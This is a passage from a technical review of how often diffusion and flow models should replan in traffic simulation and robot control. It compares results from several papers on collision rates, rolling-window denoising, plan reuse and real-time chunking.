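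The tests used three datasets. NuScenes and DeepScenario (drone recordings of dense junctions) have two positions a second, and Argoverse 2 has ten. Yadav and colleagues used a different network for Argoverse 2 to check that the effect did not depend on the design of their own network. The figures are collision rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

| Dataset | Training | Every 6 s | Every 2 s | Every 0.5 s |
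|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Ordinary | 2.97 | 2.49 | 3.95 |
| nuScenes | Own rollouts | 2.96 | 2.38 | 3.08 |
| DeepScenario | Ordinary | 2.23 | 1.75 | 4.46 |
| DeepScenario | Own rollouts | 1.90 | 1.33 | 2.92 |
| Argoverse 2 | Ordinary | 1.64 | 1.98 | 2.84 |
| Argoverse 2 | Own rollouts | 1.69 | 1.87 | 2.35 |

On nuScenes and DeepScenario, the ordinary model collided least when it replanned every two seconds. Making three plans instead of one let it respond to what the other cars had done in the meantime, but making twelve led to more collisions than making one. On Argoverse 2, it did worse with every increase in replanning frequency.

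The car's off-road rate is a more direct sign of the model's own errors, because the road doesn't move and observing it again adds no information. When the replanning interval dropped from two seconds to half a second, the ordinary model's off-road rate rose from 1.13% to 5.65% on nuScenes and from 5.64% to 22.28% on DeepScenario, but only from 13.66% to 16.67% on Argoverse 2. Yadav and colleagues suggest that Argoverse 2's denser recordings keep predictions closer to the true path from the start.

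Training on the model's own rollouts reduced the off-road rates with replanning every half second to 1.86%, 8.62% and 15.07% on the three datasets. The abstract reports that this model "improves with the replanning rate" and has up to 35% fewer collisions. The 35% reduction is relative to the ordinary model at the same half-second interval. The model trained on its own rollouts collided more often on all three datasets when it replanned every half second than when it replanned every two seconds.

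The test contained no random draws, so random switching can't explain this harm. The more likely cause is that the model predicts from positions it produced itself. Training on such positions removed between 41% and 52% of the rise in collisions that came with shortening the replanning interval from two seconds to half a second. The timing also fits this explanation. On nuScenes with half-second replanning, the models with and without this training had the same collision rate for the first 1.5 seconds, and the gap then grew to 1.7 percentage points at six seconds.

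The experiment does not explain the rest of the rise. In training, the model predicted from its own positions only twice per run, but the half-second test required it to do so eleven times, so the car may have drifted further than it did in training. The car may also have switched between manoeuvres in a milder way, because the third mode in one prediction need not represent the same manoeuvre as the third mode in the next. The other vehicles replayed a recording, so none of them would brake for a car that strayed into their path.

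Switching modes during training did hurt performance. Yadav and colleagues trained a variant whose rollout switched at each replanning to the mode closest to the recorded path. When replanning every half second, the variant's most probable path ended an average of 12.51 metres from the recorded end point, compared with 7.88 metres for the model trained with a fixed mode. Collisions rose much less, from 3.08% to 3.50%, and with replanning every two seconds the variant had fewer of them, 1.92% against 2.38%.

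Despite correcting towards the recorded path, the model trained on its own rollouts exceeded the comfort limit for jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, less often than the ordinary model (0.10% of cases against 0.44%). Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the car drifting less and so needing smaller corrections.

### When training fixes the best interval

A network learns by following gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the training loss. When a model trains on its own rollouts, a weight can affect a later prediction both directly and indirectly, by changing the earlier prediction that determined the car's position. In their standard method, Yadav and colleagues block gradients through the indirect route, so training improves each prediction while treating its starting position as fixed.

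They also trained versions with that route open, at intervals of 1.5, 2 and 3 seconds, and tested each at intervals from 0.5 to 6 seconds. Each had its lowest collision rate at the interval used in its training. The versions with the route blocked performed better at intervals shorter than those used in their training. Among these, training at 2 seconds gave the fewest collisions at every test interval of 1 second or less.

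They hypothesize that an open route allows a shortcut. The network would learn to adjust its first prediction so that two seconds later the car is somewhere easy to predict from, instead of learning to recover from a bad position. This would help only if the next prediction comes two seconds later. The experiment shows that the effect is tied to the training interval, but it doesn't test the explanation directly.

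A tester who compares several replanning intervals on a finished model may find only that the model works best at the interval its developers trained with. It is worth checking whether gradients flowed between steps during training before drawing any other conclusion from the comparison.

The best interval was also between the extremes in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026), which compares the same two kinds of training on nuScenes. The model trained in closed loop had the fewest collisions when it replanned once per second. Its advantage over the ordinary model was 27.0% at that interval and 21.5% at half a second.

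### The same diffusion model at 10 Hz and 2 Hz

Liu and colleagues directly compare two replanning rates for a model that does redraw at random. Their full-replanning baseline, DJINN-10, plans one second ahead. They ran it with k = 1 and k = 5, replanning at 10 Hz and 2 Hz respectively. The last column gives one-shot generation for scale.

| | 10 Hz | 2 Hz | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from recording (m) | 0.692 | 0.583 | 0.388 |
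| Distance at the end of the run (m) | 1.675 | 1.351 | 1.004 |
| Road users missed | 16.6% | 9.1% | 4.9% |

A road user counts as missed if none of the six predicted paths ends within two metres of the recorded end point. Replanning a fifth as often reduced the average distance by 16% and misses by 45%. Liu and colleagues had trained the model with noise added to its input history to help it tolerate its own errors, so replanning at 10 Hz did harm even with that precaution.

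The sharp fall in misses is consistent with the model having switched plans. Cars that keep switching plans end up between the recorded options, and then none of the six paths gets close to the right one. Drift would also increase misses, though, and the comparison can't separate the two. Neither model in Yadav and colleagues' experiment used random redraws, so no pair of results yet shows how much redrawing adds to the harm.

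Liu and colleagues also tested a model that predicts only the next step. Its average distance from the recording was 0.695 metres, practically the same as for DJINN-10 at 10 Hz, so planning nine further steps and discarding them hardly improved accuracy.

Liu and colleagues ran their reactivity test, the one with the slowed car, at 10 Hz but not at 2 Hz. Replanning at 2 Hz leaves half a second between plans, which is short compared with the four-second test. The slower schedule might therefore keep most of the reactivity along with its better accuracy, but the published figures don't show whether it does.

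### Where frequent replanning wins

Kapitonova and Ball (2026), in *Neuro-Inspired Inverse Learning for Planning and Control*, steer a point mass through simulated mazes. Their network deterministically outputs a single sequence of 128 actions from the current state and a target. They varied how many of those actions the simulator carried out before the network was queried again. The longest interval needed a separate network that plans 256 steps. Each result is the benchmark's own score, where higher is better, averaged over four trained networks with 100 runs each.

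| k | Small maze, score | Medium maze, score | Medium maze, success | Large maze, score | Large maze, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 164.3 | 166.8 | 100% | 220.7 | 100% |
| 32 | 164.8 | 157.9 | 100% | 202.3 | 100% |
| 64 | 165.2 | 141.1 | 100% | 191.8 | 100% |
| 128 | 161.6 | 76.0 | 84% | 95.6 | 86% |
| 256 | – | 41.7 | 32% | 27.5 | 27% |

On the two larger mazes, shorter replanning intervals were better throughout, as control engineering predicts. The setup also matches the conditions behind that prediction, because each query starts from the simulator's true state and each plan heads for a target that doesn't depend on what the network did before.

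Part of the gain from replanning more often probably comes from switching waypoints sooner rather than from correcting errors. In the larger mazes, a shortest-path program sets a series of waypoints, and the controller moves on to the next one only when it replans. With k = 64, the point mass may reach a waypoint early and lose time there until the next replanning step. That would explain why the score drops from k = 16 to k = 64 even though every run still succeeds. In the small maze, the network aims straight at the goal without waypoints, and the replanning interval made almost no difference.

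In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) tested a planner that combines ready-made policies. Each policy can head for any given subgoal, and a "jumpy" generative model predicts where it will lead over many steps at once. The planner samples hundreds of subgoal sequences, estimates the value of each and picks the best. It then chooses one action and hands over to the first policy in the sequence. Farebrother and colleagues tried five types of policy on each of seven groups of tasks, in which a four-legged robot navigated mazes or a robot arm moved cubes.

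They report that planning at every step does about 20% better on average than planning every five steps. The plain averages of the 35 success rates are closer, at 69% and 64%. Most of that gap comes from one type of policy, for which planning every five steps lowered success from 50% to 19% with two cubes, from 73% to 33% with three, and from 39% to zero with four. Without those three cases, the averages are 70% and 68%. Planning every five steps scored higher in 13 of the 35 cases, though often by less than the variation between training runs.

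Under the slower schedule, the chosen policy still reacted to the current state at every step between plans, so a longer interval delayed only the choice of subgoal and the planner's choice of action. The delay in choosing actions seems to explain the large losses. In a separate test, Farebrother and colleagues let the policy pick the first action as well, and success on the same three groups of tasks fell to 13%, 5% and zero. They note that this drop occurs with policies whose actions vary widely. With such policies, the planner picks the best of many sampled actions more often when it replans frequently.

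*Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) describes another planner of this kind, which samples candidate action sequences from a diffusion model, improves them over several rounds and scores them with learned models of the environment. The paper reports that carrying out several actions between plans saves computation with minimal loss of performance. However, as *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) points out, a planner that searches also searches more when it replans more often, so comparing replanning intervals doesn't show which of the two caused a difference in performance.

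### Which conditions differ

| | Where the new state comes from | New random plan each time | Target that stays fixed | Effect of a shorter interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, DJINN-10 | The model, for every road user | Yes | No | Less accurate |
| Yadav and colleagues, ordinary training | The model for one car, recordings for the rest | No | No | Fewer collisions down to 2 s on two of three datasets, then more |
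| Kapitonova and Ball | Simulated physics | No | Yes | Better, or no difference in the small maze |
| Farebrother and colleagues | Simulated physics | Yes, but the planner keeps the best of many | Yes | Much better in a few cases, otherwise little change |

The studies that favour frequent replanning give the planner a goal and a state that doesn't come from its own predictions. They also differ from the traffic studies in many other ways, so the table can't show which condition matters most. The ranges of k hardly overlap either. Kapitonova and Ball tested no interval shorter than 16 steps, and Liu and colleagues tested none longer than 5 with DJINN-10.

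Traffic benchmarks offer a closer comparison, because the task is much the same and the main difference is who drives the car under test. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) has an outside program drive that car and measures how well the simulated traffic responds. Replanning more than once a second generally improved the response, though not for every model, because errors also built up faster. In the Waymo competition, where the entrant's models drive all the cars, earlier work had found the most realistic results when models replanned less often than once every two seconds. *ReactSim-Bench* attributes the difference to the outside car, because without one, frequent replanning adds errors but little new information. It adds that the Waymo competition has to require replanning at least once a second, whereas a test with an outside car rewards frequent replanning without such a rule. An interval tuned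 for a high realism score may therefore be too long for testing a driving system.

Tan and colleagues found both effects in SceneDiffuser++, a single model that they used to control both the car under test and the traffic around it. Shorter replanning intervals improved the collision rate and average speed, because the car and the traffic could respond to each other sooner. With longer intervals, vehicles entered and left the scene at more realistic times and places, because the model could spread arrivals and departures over a longer plan. Someone testing emergency braking would therefore choose a shorter interval than someone studying how a street fills up.

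## Refining the old plan instead of sampling a new one

Simulated cars used to test a driving system have to respond quickly to new events. But when a diffusion model samples a new plan for them every tenth of a second, their behaviour drifts away from that of real traffic. Amortised reuse is meant to keep the cars responsive without this drift by revising the old plan a little at every step.

### The algorithm

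The simulator keeps a window of F future states for every road user. Near states contain little noise and distant states contain a lot. In the version that Jiang and colleagues use, the steps are:

1. Sample one full plan for the window, starting from pure noise.
2. Mix new noise into the plan, with more noise for states further in the future.
3. Run the network once on the whole window, which lowers the noise in every state by one level.
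4. Carry out the nearest state, which now contains no noise.
5. Add everyone's actual positions to the known past, including the position of any car that an outside program drives.
6. Shift the window forward by one step, put a state of pure noise at the far end and return to step 3.

The first two steps happen once per run. The other four repeat for every simulated tenth of a second.

The noise follows the formula from the first section, z = αx + σε, except that each state now has its own noise level. A state j steps ahead has the level t = j/F. With F = 80, the next state has α ≈ 1 and σ ≈ 0.02, so it is almost clean. Four seconds ahead, plan and noise have equal weight, and the last state is only noise. Each time the network runs, it estimates the clean scene for all 80 states. The simulator carries out the first and mixes new noise into the rest, slightly less than before because each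 state is now one step closer. Only this noisy copy of the latest estimate carries over to the next plan.

The window also contains the model's prediction of what the car under test will do. Step 5 corrects that prediction one position at a time, after the car has moved. The remaining predicted positions stay in the window until the network revises them, and the other cars' plans were made to fit them.

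### A window of four steps

Suppose the window holds four states, with noise levels of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each row below shows the window after the network runs once and a new state is added. The simulator carries out a state when its noise level reaches 0. A dash marks a state outside the window.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | State 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | – | – |
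| Run 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | – |
| Run 2 | – | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Run 3 | – | – | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Run 4 | – | – | – | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Run 5 | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0.25 |

State 4 and every later state enter the window as pure noise and go through four refinements, one at each place in the window, before the simulator carries them out. States 1, 2 and 3 go through only one, two and three refinements respectively, but they start from the full plan, which has already been through 16 denoising steps.

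Ruhe, Heek and colleagues (2024), in *Rolling Diffusion Models*, point out that a diffusion model determines rough structure while the noise is high and fine detail only when it is low. In a rolling window, a car's decision to turn left can therefore form while the turn is still far off, and its exact path through the turn comes later.

Their method also starts differently. It fills the window with pure noise and begins denoising the nearer states first. With four states, the noise levels go from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0.75, 1, 1, 1), then (0.5, 0.75, 1, 1), then (0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1), which is the first row of the table. Every state therefore gets exactly four refinements. For an 80-state window, this start-up would take 79 runs of the network at one level per run, while sampling a full plan first, as Jiang and colleagues do, takes 16. *Rolling-WAM* (2026), a robot model that predicts video and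 actions together, starts the same way but fills its window with action chunks instead of single states, so the robot carries out a whole chunk before each shift.

The network can also run more than once between shifts. In an example from Ruhe and colleagues, it runs four times per shift on an eight-frame video window, so each frame gets 8 × 4 = 32 refinements. In general, refining each state N times with a window of F states takes N/F runs per simulated step.

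They also say that rolling diffusion is not inherently faster than generating frames singly or in blocks if every frame gets the same number of network evaluations. A model that generates eight frames together in 32 denoising steps, and uses all eight, also runs its network four times per frame. The large saving in traffic simulation is relative to full replanning at k = 1, which discards 79 of every 80 states it generates. A rolling window lets the model receive the current scene before each step, using about as much computation as carrying out every plan to its end.

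### Training on uneven noise

An ordinary diffusion model is poorly suited to this algorithm. All the states in each of its training examples have the same noise level, so the model is never trained on a window that is nearly clean at one end and pure noise at the other. Using it in a rolling window would create a distribution shift from the first step, before the rollout contained any errors. The network also needs each state's noise level as an input, because otherwise it has no direct indication of how reliable each state is.

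*TEDi* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) brought the rolling window to character animation. It keeps a buffer of increasingly noisy body poses. Each run of the network produces one finished pose, which leaves the front of the buffer while a new pose of pure noise joins the back. In two-thirds of the training examples, every pose had its own random noise level, and in the other third the levels rose steadily from the first pose to the last. A version trained with one noise level for all poses produced less varied and less stable long sequences. In a survey, 34 of 55 people chose TEDi's motions as the most varied of four methods.

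Ruhe and colleagues turned the idea into a general method for video and physical simulation. They train the model on a mix of noise levels from the start-up and rolling phases, and the mix affects the quality of the results. They tested the method on video clips of human activities using Fréchet Video Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real videos (lower is better). A version trained without extra rolling-phase examples scored 60.3, slightly worse than the 58.1 of a standard diffusion model that generated the video in blocks. Adding rolling-phase examples at a rate of 70% improved the score to 48.9, and a revised start-up schedule improved it further to 39.8.

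Those scores are for clips in which the model generated only every eighth frame, so a lot changed from one frame to the next. When it generated every frame, the rolling model did worse than standard diffusion:

| | Every eighth frame, 24 steps | Every frame, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion, blocks of 11 frames | 58.1 | 123.7 |
| Standard diffusion, one frame at a time | – | 1,369 |
| Rolling diffusion | 39.8 | 211.2 |

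Ruhe and colleagues suggest a reason. Some of the future is always partly visible during training, so when the frames are nearly identical, the network can copy outlines from the clearer frames to the noisier ones and has less need to learn what a plausible video looks like. Traffic at ten steps a second also changes little between steps, so a traffic model might have the same weakness, although copying a car's position is less useful than copying a still background.

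The window must also be long enough to hold a plan. In a simulation of turbulent fluid, Ruhe and colleagues compared the spatial patterns in generated and real flows after 48 frames. With eight generated frames in the window, rolling diffusion had an error of 418, compared with 1,159 for standard diffusion with blocks of the same length. With two generated frames, rolling diffusion had the larger error, 1,569 compared with 726 for standard diffusion.

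*Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues, 2024) trains on the widest range of noise patterns. Each step in each training example gets an independent random noise level. The user can choose any schedule at run time by filling in a grid with one row per denoising step, one column per future state and a noise level in each cell. The model generates the whole sequence at once if the levels in each row are equal, and works as a rolling window if they rise from left to right. Chen and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, this training maximises a lower bound on the probability of the data for all noise patterns at once. One condition is that the network is flexible enough to do well on all of them. In practice, the network's size is limited, and some of its training goes to patterns that the simulator will never use.

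The model generated 1,000 frames of Minecraft video without breaking down, well beyond the length of its training clips. Two versions of the same network that were trained differently diverged quickly. The rollouts also used a second technique, in which the model treats its own past frames as slightly noisy, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of uneven noise.

Jiang and colleagues use a narrower mixture for traffic. Half of their training examples have the same noise level throughout, which prepares the network to sample the first plan. The other half have the rolling window's rising noise levels. This lets them run one trained network under all three schedules. *Streaming Generation of Co-Speech Gestures via Accelerated Rolling Diffusion* (2025) applies the rolling window to gestures that accompany speech, again with a start-up phase followed by a rolling phase.

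### SceneDiffuser under three schedules

Jiang and colleagues tested their medium-sized model this way on driving scenes from the Waymo competition, simulating each scene for 80 steps. They also ran a larger model, but without full replanning.

| Schedule | Function evaluations | Realism, medium model | Realism, large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot generation | 16 | 0.730 | 0.736 |
| Full replanning, k = 1 | 1,280 | 0.492 | – |
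| Amortised reuse | 96 | 0.673 | 0.703 |

Full replanning used the most computation and gave by far the least realistic traffic. Amortised reuse recovered about three-quarters of the realism that full replanning lost. The gap between one-shot generation and amortised reuse shrank from 0.057 to 0.033 in the larger model.

Jiang and colleagues' figure of 16 times fewer evaluations leaves out the first plan. With it included, the reduction over a run of T steps is a factor of N × T/(N + T), where N = 16. That factor is 8.9 for 20 steps, 13.3 for 80 and 15.6 for 600, so the first plan matters mainly in short simulations.

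The realism score is the Waymo competition's composite score, based on nine statistics for each road user, including speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object and whether the road user leaves the road. For each statistic, the evaluation builds a histogram of the values from all 32 rollouts and calculates how probable the recorded values are under it. It averages the results over time and over road users, then combines the nine statistics with fixed weights. Recorded traffic scores 0.819, cars that keep a constant velocity score 0.381 and random movement scores 0.144. The 0.492 for full replanning is closer to the constant-velocity score than to the score for one-shot generation.

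The histograms combine all 80 steps, so they don't show when anything happened. A car that brakes about two seconds in can have the same speed histogram as one that brakes about six seconds in. A simulated car that reacts a little late may therefore lose hardly any points, which is a serious limitation for using the score to choose a schedule for testing.

The experiment also departed from the official competition rules in two ways. The model received the recording's list of which road users were visible at each moment, including future moments. Where the list marked a road user as not visible, Jiang and colleagues filled in its positions by linearly interpolating or extrapolating from the generated ones. Both departures applied to all the schedules, so they affect comparisons with other competition entries more than the comparison in the table.

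A third departure matters more for interpreting the table: a single model moved the autonomous vehicle and all the other road users in the same step, although the competition requires the two to be kept separate. The model generated every car's motion, so full replanning had no outside events to respond to. The test could therefore measure the harm of full replanning but not its benefit, and one-shot generation's inability to react did not hurt its results.

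The run and the window were also both 80 steps long, so 79 of the 80 states that the simulator carried out were already in the window as noisy versions of the first plan. The simulator would have reached the first state added at the far end in the ninth second, after the run was over. The score of 0.673 therefore measures how well amortised reuse maintains one good plan for eight seconds, but not what happens after that plan has left the window.

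The separate results for the large model are more mixed than the composite score:

| | One-shot generation | Amortised reuse | Recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed score | 0.399 | 0.310 | 0.476 |
| Acceleration score | 0.225 | 0.389 | 0.478 |
| Staying on the road, score | 0.893 | 0.833 | 1.000 |
| Average distance from recording (m) | 2.44 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Distance for the best of 32 rollouts (m) | 1.10 | 1.77 | 0 |

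Amortised reuse was much better on acceleration and worse on the other eight statistics. It may also have produced less varied traffic. In the last two rows, its average rollout was only slightly further from the recording than that of one-shot generation, but its best rollout was 60% further away, as one would expect if its 32 rollouts resembled each other more.

Amortised reuse gave the best closed-loop result among the diffusion models compared. Two non-diffusion models, MVTE and Trajeglish, did better, scoring 0.732 and 0.735 while replanning ten times a second. So frequent replanning does not always destroy realism, and reusing plans addresses a problem that is less severe in some other kinds of model.

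### What reuse costs in reactivity

Unlike the SceneDiffuser test, the experiment by Liu and colleagues included an outside event, a car that slowed down contrary to the model's prediction. Their rolling models plan five steps ahead with the shorter window and ten with the longer one. The results below also include a model that predicts only the next step, starting from pure noise each time.

| | Collision rate with the slowed car | Prediction time (min) | Road users missed |
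|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning, F = 10, k = 1 | 0.014 | 0.69 | 16.6% |
| Next step only | 0.016 | 0.68 | 16.8% |
| Rolling, 5 steps ahead | 0.019 | 0.34 | 16.0% |
| Rolling, 10 steps ahead | 0.024 | 0.20 | 14.2% |

Reuse therefore saves time but reduces reactivity. The longer window is faster because each state stays in it for more steps and so needs fewer refinements per step.

Both rolling models hit the slowed car more often than the model that doesn't plan ahead at all. The old plan itself is the more likely cause of the extra collisions, since a lack of foresight can't explain them. The evidence is weak for the shorter window, which had only about 13 more collisions than the next-step model in 4,320 runs per model. That difference could be chance. The longer window had about 43 more collisions than full replanning, which is harder to attribute to chance.

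According to Liu and colleagues, a longer window makes the simulator less reactive because the state it is about to carry out has already had more of its noise removed, so the network has less freedom to change it. They show one scene in which a car with the shorter window avoids the slowed car and a car with the longer window hits it.

Training probably adds to the problem. The noisy future in a training example is the real future plus noise, so any information it contains about the future is accurate, and the network learns to rely on it. In a rollout, the window contains a plan that the model made before the other car slowed down, but the network cannot detect that this plan is less reliable than the futures in its training examples.

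A rough calculation gives an idea of how strongly an old plan can weigh against a change of mind. Jiang and colleagues divide positions by 80 metres before adding noise. In their window, the noise on a car's position is therefore about 1.6 metres for the next state and 16 metres for the state one second ahead. One such state reveals little about the plan, but 80 of them together can reveal a lot. If two possible plans are dⱼ metres apart at step j, the noisy window favours the one it came from by average log-odds of

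½ × Σ (αⱼdⱼ / 80σⱼ)².

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres a second and its old plan is to carry on. The car ahead brakes, and the first car now needs to stop within two seconds. The formula gives log-odds of about 6.7, or roughly 800 to 1, in favour of carrying on. The network's information about the braking car has to outweigh those odds.

For the traffic island in the previous section, where the paths to the left and right are never more than 8 metres apart, the log-odds are only 0.09, or odds of 1.1 to 1. With this much noise, the old plan hardly helps the car keep to one side, so the car has to rely mostly on its recent movement.

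The calculation uses only positions and assumes a network that combines its evidence perfectly, so it doesn't predict what SceneDiffuser would do. But it suggests that a rolling window preserves large decisions, such as whether to stop, much better than small ones. Nobody has tested the slowed car with an 80-step window, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

Full replanning twice a second is competitive with the rolling window. It stayed closer to the recording than either rolling model. It also samples a fifth as many plans as replanning at every step, so it should take about 0.14 minutes, less than the faster rolling model. Liu and colleagues did not test the reactivity of full replanning at this rate.

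### When the plan rests on false forecasts

A plan for the traffic can become outdated even if no car does anything dramatic, because it assumes something about where the tested car will go, and the driving system may choose a different path at any step. The same problem arises for simulators that generate the camera images a driving system receives. Wong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Point as Skeleton*, propose a way to use forecasts without carrying their effects forward.

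In Wong and colleagues' simulator, the driving system outputs a short series of waypoints at each step. The simulator carries out the first, which becomes a committed state. The remaining waypoints are forecasts, which the system may revise when it receives the next image. The researchers found problems both when an image generator ignores these forecasts and when it uses them.

When the generator ignored the forecasts, slow or partly hidden vehicles tended to stop moving in the video. Wong and colleagues explain this with the identity

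p(next image | past) = ∫ p(next image | past, future) × p(future | past) d(future).

When the model doesn't know the future, each denoising step follows an average over all possible futures. If the vehicle moves in some and stands still in others, the denoising directions partly cancel out. This can't be the full explanation, because a diffusion model that computed the average exactly would still generate moving and stationary vehicles in the right proportions. The averaging may make the task harder for an imperfect network, which then falls back on copying the previous image.

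Using the forecasts made the vehicles move more naturally. But in an ordinary rolling window, the half-finished images contain traces of the forecasts. If the driving system planned to change lanes but brakes instead, the next image develops from a half-finished image partly shaped by the planned lane change.

Wong and colleagues call their solution Reset-and-Roll. At each step, the window contains the recent images and one noisy image for the present moment. The generator runs the first denoising step with only the committed past and present positions, then saves a copy of the still-noisy image and its noise level. Next, it adds the forecasts and continues denoising until the image is finished and the driving system can use it. Before the next step, it discards every half-finished image that the forecasts influenced, returns to the saved copy, and continues from there with the positions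 that actually occurred.

The method needs no training beyond that of Diffusion Forcing. However, it repeats work, because the generator discards all the refinements it made after saving the copy.

It is still unclear how much the reset improves the images. In a test with altered routes, the vehicles in the generated video overlapped with their intended positions by 59.9%, compared with 54.7% for an adapted version of FreeVS, an earlier method. But Wong and colleagues' system also uses coloured 3D points from the original recording to guide the images, and their ablations vary these inputs rather than the reset. The test also used routes fixed in advance, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. The forecasts therefore came true, so the test did not show how well the reset handles wrong forecasts.

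The reset is also difficult to transfer to traffic models. An image generator can separate the present image from the forecasts, but a traffic model's window consists entirely of forecasts, so discarding everything they have influenced would amount to full replanning. A less drastic option would be to add extra noise to the window whenever the tested car departs from the model's prediction, to give the network more freedom to change the plan. A model trained as in Diffusion Forcing could accept such a window because its training covers all kinds of noise patterns. SceneDiffuser's training covers only equal noise levels and one fixed rising pattern, so it would probably need further training first.

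## Keeping successive plans consistent without a rolling window

A rolling window works only with a model trained for it. Other methods still generate separate plans but tie each new plan to the previous one, and several work with an ordinary diffusion or flow model. Most come from robotics, where a mismatch between plans does more harm because the robot keeps moving while the model computes.

### Computing time in robots and simulators

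In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) used π0.5, a flow model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It plans 50 actions at a time, each lasting 20 milliseconds. Producing a plan takes 76 milliseconds on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, and sending data to and from the robot takes another 10 to 20. By the time a plan arrives, the robot is at least four steps past the position the plan started from.

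One remedy is to stop the robot after each plan while it computes the next. Physical Intelligence's robots used to do this, according to the company's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025), but the pauses slowed the work and created a distribution shift, because the training data contained none. The alternative is to compute the next plan while the robot carries out the current one. This avoids the pauses, but the robot may have to switch abruptly between plans in mid-movement.

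It also acts on older information. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives an example in which planning takes 100 milliseconds and each action takes 20. The first usable action then depends on an observation 100 milliseconds old, the next on one 120 milliseconds old, and so on.

A traffic simulator can pause for as long as the model takes to compute a plan, so no car moves in the meantime and the plan's first step starts from the current scene. The delay therefore only makes the simulation take longer to run, unless the simulation has to keep pace with real hardware or a human driver.

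Robotics papers express the delay as a number of steps, d. For most traffic simulations d = 0, so results without delay are the most relevant, and gains that appear only at longer delays don't apply. Switching between equally plausible plans is still a problem at d = 0.

### Adding noise to the old plan

A new plan need not start from pure noise. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, added some noise to the previous plan and removed it again, which they called warm-starting. On a simulated walking robot, performance fell only slightly when they used a tenth of the usual denoising steps. Zhou, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Online Replanning with Diffusion Models*, developed this into a fuller replanning method:

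1. Remove the states that the robot has already passed, and put its actual state at the front.
2. Repeat the plan's last state until the plan is back to its full length.
3. Add as much noise as a plan contains part of the way through denoising.
4. Denoise from there, resetting the first state to the actual one after each step.

Every state gets the same amount of noise, as in ordinary training, so the model needs no retraining.

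In Zhou and colleagues' maze tests, planning from scratch took 256 denoising steps. In the largest maze with random goals, the method scored 160.9 with 40 steps of re-noising, 195.4 with 80 and 197.7 with all 256. These scores don't reflect re-noising alone, because the system also chooses when to replan and starts from scratch if the old plan looks too poor to fix.

The amount of noise limits how much of the plan can change. In one of the paper's examples, the old plan ran into a wall, and it still did after 40 steps of re-noising, but after 80 steps it went around the wall. In another example, the old plan was so bad that neither 40 nor 80 steps fixed it, and only a plan sampled from scratch avoided the wall.

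The calculation from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much noise the junction model would need. The same car planned to carry on at 15 metres a second but now has to stop within two seconds. If the model's 16 denoising steps are evenly spaced and the simulator re-noises the plan by 4 of them, the old positions still favour carrying on by log-odds of about 120. The log-odds fall to 21 with 8 steps and to 3.5, or 34 to 1, with 12. The rolling window's log-odds of 6.7 correspond to about 11 steps, so giving the plan the same freedom to change would save only a third of the computation of a fresh sample. Re-noising does badly here because it adds equal noise to near and distant states. The two plans are 105 metres apart eight seconds ahead, so the distant states reveal the old plan unless the noise is heavy.

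Repeating the last state is also a poor fit for traffic, because a moving car would appear to stop abruptly at the end of its plan. Repetition suits a maze, where the plan ends at the goal, but a traffic simulator would have to extend the car's motion instead.

### Averaging overlapping plans

If the simulator replans before a plan runs out, several recent plans contain a position for the current moment. Temporal ensembling uses the average of these positions, sometimes weighted. It needs no retraining and no extra function evaluations per plan, but the model must replan often enough for the plans to overlap.

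Averaging smooths out small differences between plans for the same manoeuvre, but it fails when the plans contain different manoeuvres. The average of a path to the left of the traffic island and one to the right leads into the island. A regression policy fails for the same reason. Averaging also delays reactions. If ten plans count equally and only the newest includes braking, the car brakes at about a tenth of the planned strength.

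Black, Galliker and Levine found that averaging did poorly in their simulated tasks even without delay. On real robots with 100 or 200 milliseconds of added delay, it caused oscillations strong enough to trigger the robots' protective stop. Averaging did better in other robot tests, described below. It is probably safe within a lane but risky wherever drivers have a choice.

### Real-time chunking

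Black, Galliker and Levine treat the next plan as a picture with a missing part. Diffusion and flow models can fill in, or inpaint, the missing part of an image so that it fits the rest. Their method, real-time chunking (RTC), does the same with a plan:

1. The robot carries out at least k actions of its current plan. The program then takes the latest observation and starts computing a new plan.
2. The program estimates the delay d as the longest of the last ten delays.
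3. It ties the first d actions of the new plan to the old plan at full strength, because the robot will have carried these out before the new plan is ready.
4. It generates the remaining actions, pulling them towards the old plan where the two overlap. The pull weakens with distance.
5. The robot switches to the new plan as soon as it is ready.

If i counts the actions of the new plan from 0, the weight W of the pull is

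W = 1 for i < d,
W = c(e^c − 1)/(e − 1), with c = (F − k − i)/(F − k − d + 1), for d ≤ i < F − k,
W = 0 for the last k actions.

With F = 16, k = 5 and d = 4, the first four actions have weight 1. The weights of the next seven fall from 0.71 to 0.01, and the last five actions are unconstrained.

The pull acts during denoising. At each step, the program estimates the finished plan, subtracts it from the old plan and multiplies the difference by W. It then works backwards through the network, as in training, to find how to change the noisy plan so that the difference shrinks. It adds this correction to the network's own output with strength

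min(β, (τ² + (1 − τ)²) / (τ(1 − τ))),

where τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean plan. The fraction is infinite at τ = 0, so β caps it at 5. With five denoising steps, the strengths are 5, 4.25, 2.17, 2.17 and 4.25. With much higher caps, the plans diverged. The method needs no retraining, but the backward passes raise the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

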